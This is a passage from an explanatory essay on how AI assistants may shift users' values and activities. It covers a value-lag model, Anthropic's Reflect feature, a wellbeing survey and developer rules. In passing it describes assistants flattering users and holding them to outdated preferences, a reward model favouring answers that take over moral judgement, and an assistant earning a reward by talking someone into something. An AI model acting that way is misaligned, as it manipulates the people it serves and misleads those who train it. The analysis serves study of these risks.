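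Dai and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, discussed one way to decide whether such a shift is harmful. They imagined a person in a safe environment who could choose which experiences to have, and have them only when ready. That person could try waterboarding, or a year of instant worksheets, without being rushed. Nobody can run this procedure, but it suggests that a new experience is less worrying if people can approach it gradually and back out.

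### Assistants that hold people back

An assistant can also do harm by preventing change. Suppose the teacher told it in September that she wanted to become head of department. By March she has doubts, but the assistant remembers what she said and still begins every answer with advice on getting promoted.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this danger. Each simulated person has values V and lives among social norms E, which change over time. Each also has an assistant with its own picture, M, of that person's values. In the simplest version, these are the changes at every step:

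change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them, w is how fast the person learns from their surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. Because M is an average of the person's past values, it always lags behind their current ones.

If norms move at a steady speed v, the person ends up v × (1 + α/λ) ÷ w behind them. At the model's default settings (w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1), someone with an assistant is 40 steps behind the norms, and someone without one is 20 steps behind. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is 120 steps. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the total error grows as α increases, so in this model no fixed amount of pull is better than none.

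People in the model stop using an assistant when its picture of them no longer fits, but this doesn't protect them because the gap rarely gets large enough to make them stop. The gap between V and M settles at v/λ, or ten steps, regardless of how strong the pull is. At the default speed of change, people would still use the assistant 99.8% of the time. It seems to understand them perfectly, even though both they and its picture of them are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery makes it worse by hiding the small gap.

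They also simulated a sudden shift in norms. A population with weak pull recovered quickly, while one with strong pull (α = 0.5) seemed stuck for the rest of the 150-step run. Under the model's equations, it would eventually recover if nothing else changed, but at the default settings for w and λ, the last part of the gap closes about six times more slowly than without an assistant.

The model's relevance to real assistants is doubtful. It defines doing well as fitting current norms, so anything that slows people's adaptation to those norms counts as harm almost by definition. If the norms were getting worse, the same lag would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. They also assume that an assistant only pulls people towards their past, whereas a real one can suggest something the person teaching it has never considered.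 Nobody has measured α for actual users. Some evidence supports one part of the model, since leading AI models tend to pick a user's old preference after a life event has changed it.

The proposed remedy is an assistant that influences someone less while they are out of step with their surroundings and returns to its usual influence once they have caught up. In the simulations, this works best if the assistant also updates its picture of the person faster, because otherwise the old picture later starts to push them back. But the assistant would need to know which norms a person ought to catch up with, and a developer couldn't specify those without answering most of the questions above. For the teacher, it may be enough for the assistant to treat what she said in September as six months old and ask whether it still holds.

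### Harm to one person and narrowing across many

A shift can be acceptable to each user and still cause harm when many people make it. Suppose each of a school's 30 teachers spends five fewer hours a week talking with students and five more preparing materials, and each would accept the change on Christman's test. The students lose 150 hours of conversation a week. If only one teacher had made the change, a student could have gone to another.

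Variety can also be valuable in itself. Suppose two teachers estimate how many hours of practice a class needs, and the right answer is 16. If one says 10 and the other says 20, their squared errors are 36 and 16, an average of 26. If they average their estimates, they get 15, which has a squared error of only 1. If an assistant leads both of them to say 11, their average squared error falls slightly, to 25, but the squared error of their combined estimate rises from 1 to 25. This arithmetic applies only to questions with a right answer, but something similar may hold for ways of teaching, since a school learns what works partly because its teachers try different things.

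Tomašev and colleagues also study convergence. In their example, a value of +1 suits one group's circumstances and a value of −1 suits the other's. Each person is drawn towards other people's values as well as towards the value that suits their own group. If the two forces are equally strong, the groups settle at +1/3 and −1/3. If social influence is much stronger, both groups end up near zero, which suits neither.

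That convergence comes from people influencing each other, and the assistant's influence drops out of the equations once people's values have settled. Assistants do cause convergence in an extension of the model, where a developer gives all of them the same set of values. Distinct groups then drift towards the developer's values even if they have little contact with each other. This case is closer to the real worry, because a few companies supply most assistants.

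Another extension lets norms change in response to what people value. If institutions adapt to people as fast as people adapt to institutions, norms change half as fast as outside conditions require, or a third as fast when everyone has a default assistant. Slower change may be good or bad, but a user who checks only her own preferences would never notice it.

### Asking first, other people and breaks

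An assistant could ask the teacher what she thinks before it gives its own view. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. They also liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. The experiment involved simple decisions, and no one seems to have tested whether asking first protects people's value priorities. Researchers could easily adapt Rahman and colleagues' study to test this by having half the participants write their advice before the chat.

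Asking someone for a view also affects the view. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options. An assistant that asks "How important is your career here?" has already suggested an answer. A plain "What do you think so far?" is probably safer.

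There is even less direct evidence for pointing users to other people. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw others more when they gave up assistants for two weeks, but a suggestion to phone a friend is a much weaker push than having no assistant. The suggestion could also backfire. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who asked for a human listener and got a stranger were disappointed. An assistant should probably suggest someone the teacher already trusts, such as the colleague who taught the same student last year.

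Breaks have at least been tested experimentally. Two weeks off the sites made people slightly less lonely, but the researchers paid them and blocked their access. A break may be more useful to the teacher as a test of whether convenience explains her drift.

Warnings have a mixed record against persuasion, since they reduced the influence of a political chatbot but not of a slanted autocomplete. They seem even less likely to stop the teacher's drift, because worksheets would still take half as long if she knew the assistant's help was uneven. Penalising an assistant during training for changing people's preferences wouldn't prevent that drift. Her school could do more by reserving hours for students in the timetable, or by leaving worksheets out of her appraisal.

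### Usage summaries

In July 2026, Anthropic released a test version of a feature called Reflect. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), it summarises when someone used Claude, and what for, over the past one to twelve months. Users can also set quiet hours or a reminder to take a break, both of which are easy to dismiss. Reflect occasionally asks questions too, including what users would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude were faster at it.

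That question addresses the problem of uneven help. It is also the kind of prompt Christman's test calls for, because it gets people to pay attention while a change is still happening. But the summary covers only what happened in Claude, so the teacher would see the 42 worksheets she made in March and nothing about the talks she didn't have. To notice an activity shift, she would need a record of her whole week, or at least a note of how she wanted to spend it.

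Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) points out that the feature uses Claude to help people decide when not to use Claude. Anthropic designs the questions, even though it would lose usage if people turned to Claude less, and the page's tips on working with Claude more effectively could well lead to more use. The feature also poses a privacy risk. Its summaries leave out incognito chats and any conversation connected to a health tool, but Anthropic accepts that even a high-level summary can reveal sensitive patterns.

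Reflect reaches only some users. According to Anthropic's help pages, people have to turn on Claude's memory to use it, and the summary isn't available on phones or on the plans that companies buy for their staff, so a teacher whose school pays for her account might not get it. Anthropic consulted outside experts on digital wellbeing when it designed Reflect, but has published no evidence that the feature changes what anyone does. The company could test this fairly cheaply by giving Reflect to a random half of eligible users and asking both groups a few months later how they want to spend their time and how they actually spend it.

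### Deliberate use and wellbeing

The best argument for such tools comes from Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), which reports that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, gives the details. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage records. Minutes of use, active days, number of conversations and time since joining had almost no relationship with any of four measures of wellbeing, even among the heaviest users of the ordinary chat service. People who used AI on purpose, and not out of habit, scored higher on all four:

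| Measure of wellbeing | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Feeling capable | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

These links are modest. Deliberate use accounts for about 13% of the differences between people in self-knowledge and 3% of those in life satisfaction. Most participants (86%) called their use of AI a deliberate choice, though 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit.

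The study doesn't show that deliberate use makes people better off, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Unhappiness may lead people to open Claude out of habit, or a settled job and good friends may make it easier to be deliberate about everything, including AI. Only an experiment that made some people more deliberate could separate these explanations.

The evidence that approach matters more than amount is also weaker than it looks. People reported both their wellbeing and their deliberateness in a survey, so anyone who tends to describe themselves favourably will score high on both. The amount of use came from Anthropic's records, which don't depend on how people describe themselves. Wellbeing would therefore probably correlate more strongly with deliberateness than with amount of use, even if approach and amount mattered equally.

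A correlation near zero also does not mean that the amount of use makes no difference, because heavy use might help some people and harm others. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily use was associated with more depression, but that result has the same problem with cause and effect.

The only decline in the second survey was in how capable people felt, which fell slightly from March, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. In that youngest group, 25% thought AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those 45 or older. This would fit the idea that people lose skills they stop practising. But growth in Claude use didn't explain the decline, and many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable. Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and those who didn't may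 have felt differently.

Outside researchers had further doubts. Jon-Patrick Allem of Rutgers University said Anthropic could easily have used established questionnaires instead of writing its own, and questioned whether the results apply to other people. Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University noted the company's conflict of interest but found the results plausible.

The bigger limitation for judging a shift is that the study measured how people felt about their own lives. A teacher could feel satisfied, act deliberately and like her worksheets even if her students had nobody to talk to.

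### Developers' rules and better defaults

Some developers have written rules about dependence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get different help. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, that tells assistants to support people's ties to the wider world.

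Anthropic's rule is close to Christman's test and has the same weakness, because the assistant has to guess what the teacher would think if she reflected. Outsiders can at least check an assistant's behaviour against published rules. But a rule helps only as far as training makes the assistant follow it, and Sharma and colleagues found that a model used to score Claude's answers sometimes gave a higher score to one that took over a person's moral judgement.

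One of Christiano's broader suggestions in 2018 was to change defaults, because the designers of potentially manipulative technology may be able to hugely influence how people's values develop just by choosing what happens when users do nothing. He thought this would matter most for people who have no strong views about how their preferences should change, or who don't clearly see how today's choices will affect them. That describes the teacher, whose planning software could open with her timetable for the week instead of a box that says "Create a worksheet". She could still make as many worksheets as she liked.

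Defaults take little effort to set up and leave people free to choose, but someone has to decide what they should be. A timetable that starts with 20 hours for students reflects a view about what teachers should do. Letting a teacher enter her own target at the start of term avoids most of this problem, provided she can easily change it later. Otherwise the default becomes another way to hold her to what she wanted in September.

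Christiano also wanted more research into how people deliberate well and what corrupts their values. He suggested giving very wise people more influence, for example by helping them earn others' trust, though it is unclear who would choose these people.

His most ambitious suggestion was to build, early on, AIs that are better at helping people work out what they want. He expected AI systems eventually to do most of the thinking about this problem, but worried about how much harm people could suffer before then from systems that were good at manipulation and bad at clarifying people's wishes. But nobody has a reliable score for training such an assistant. If a developer rewards it whenever the teacher says she understands herself better, it can earn the reward by talking her into something. Asking her again a year later would help a little, as would asking whether she had seen the opposing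 arguments. The developer could also ask her sister and her students, who might have a view.
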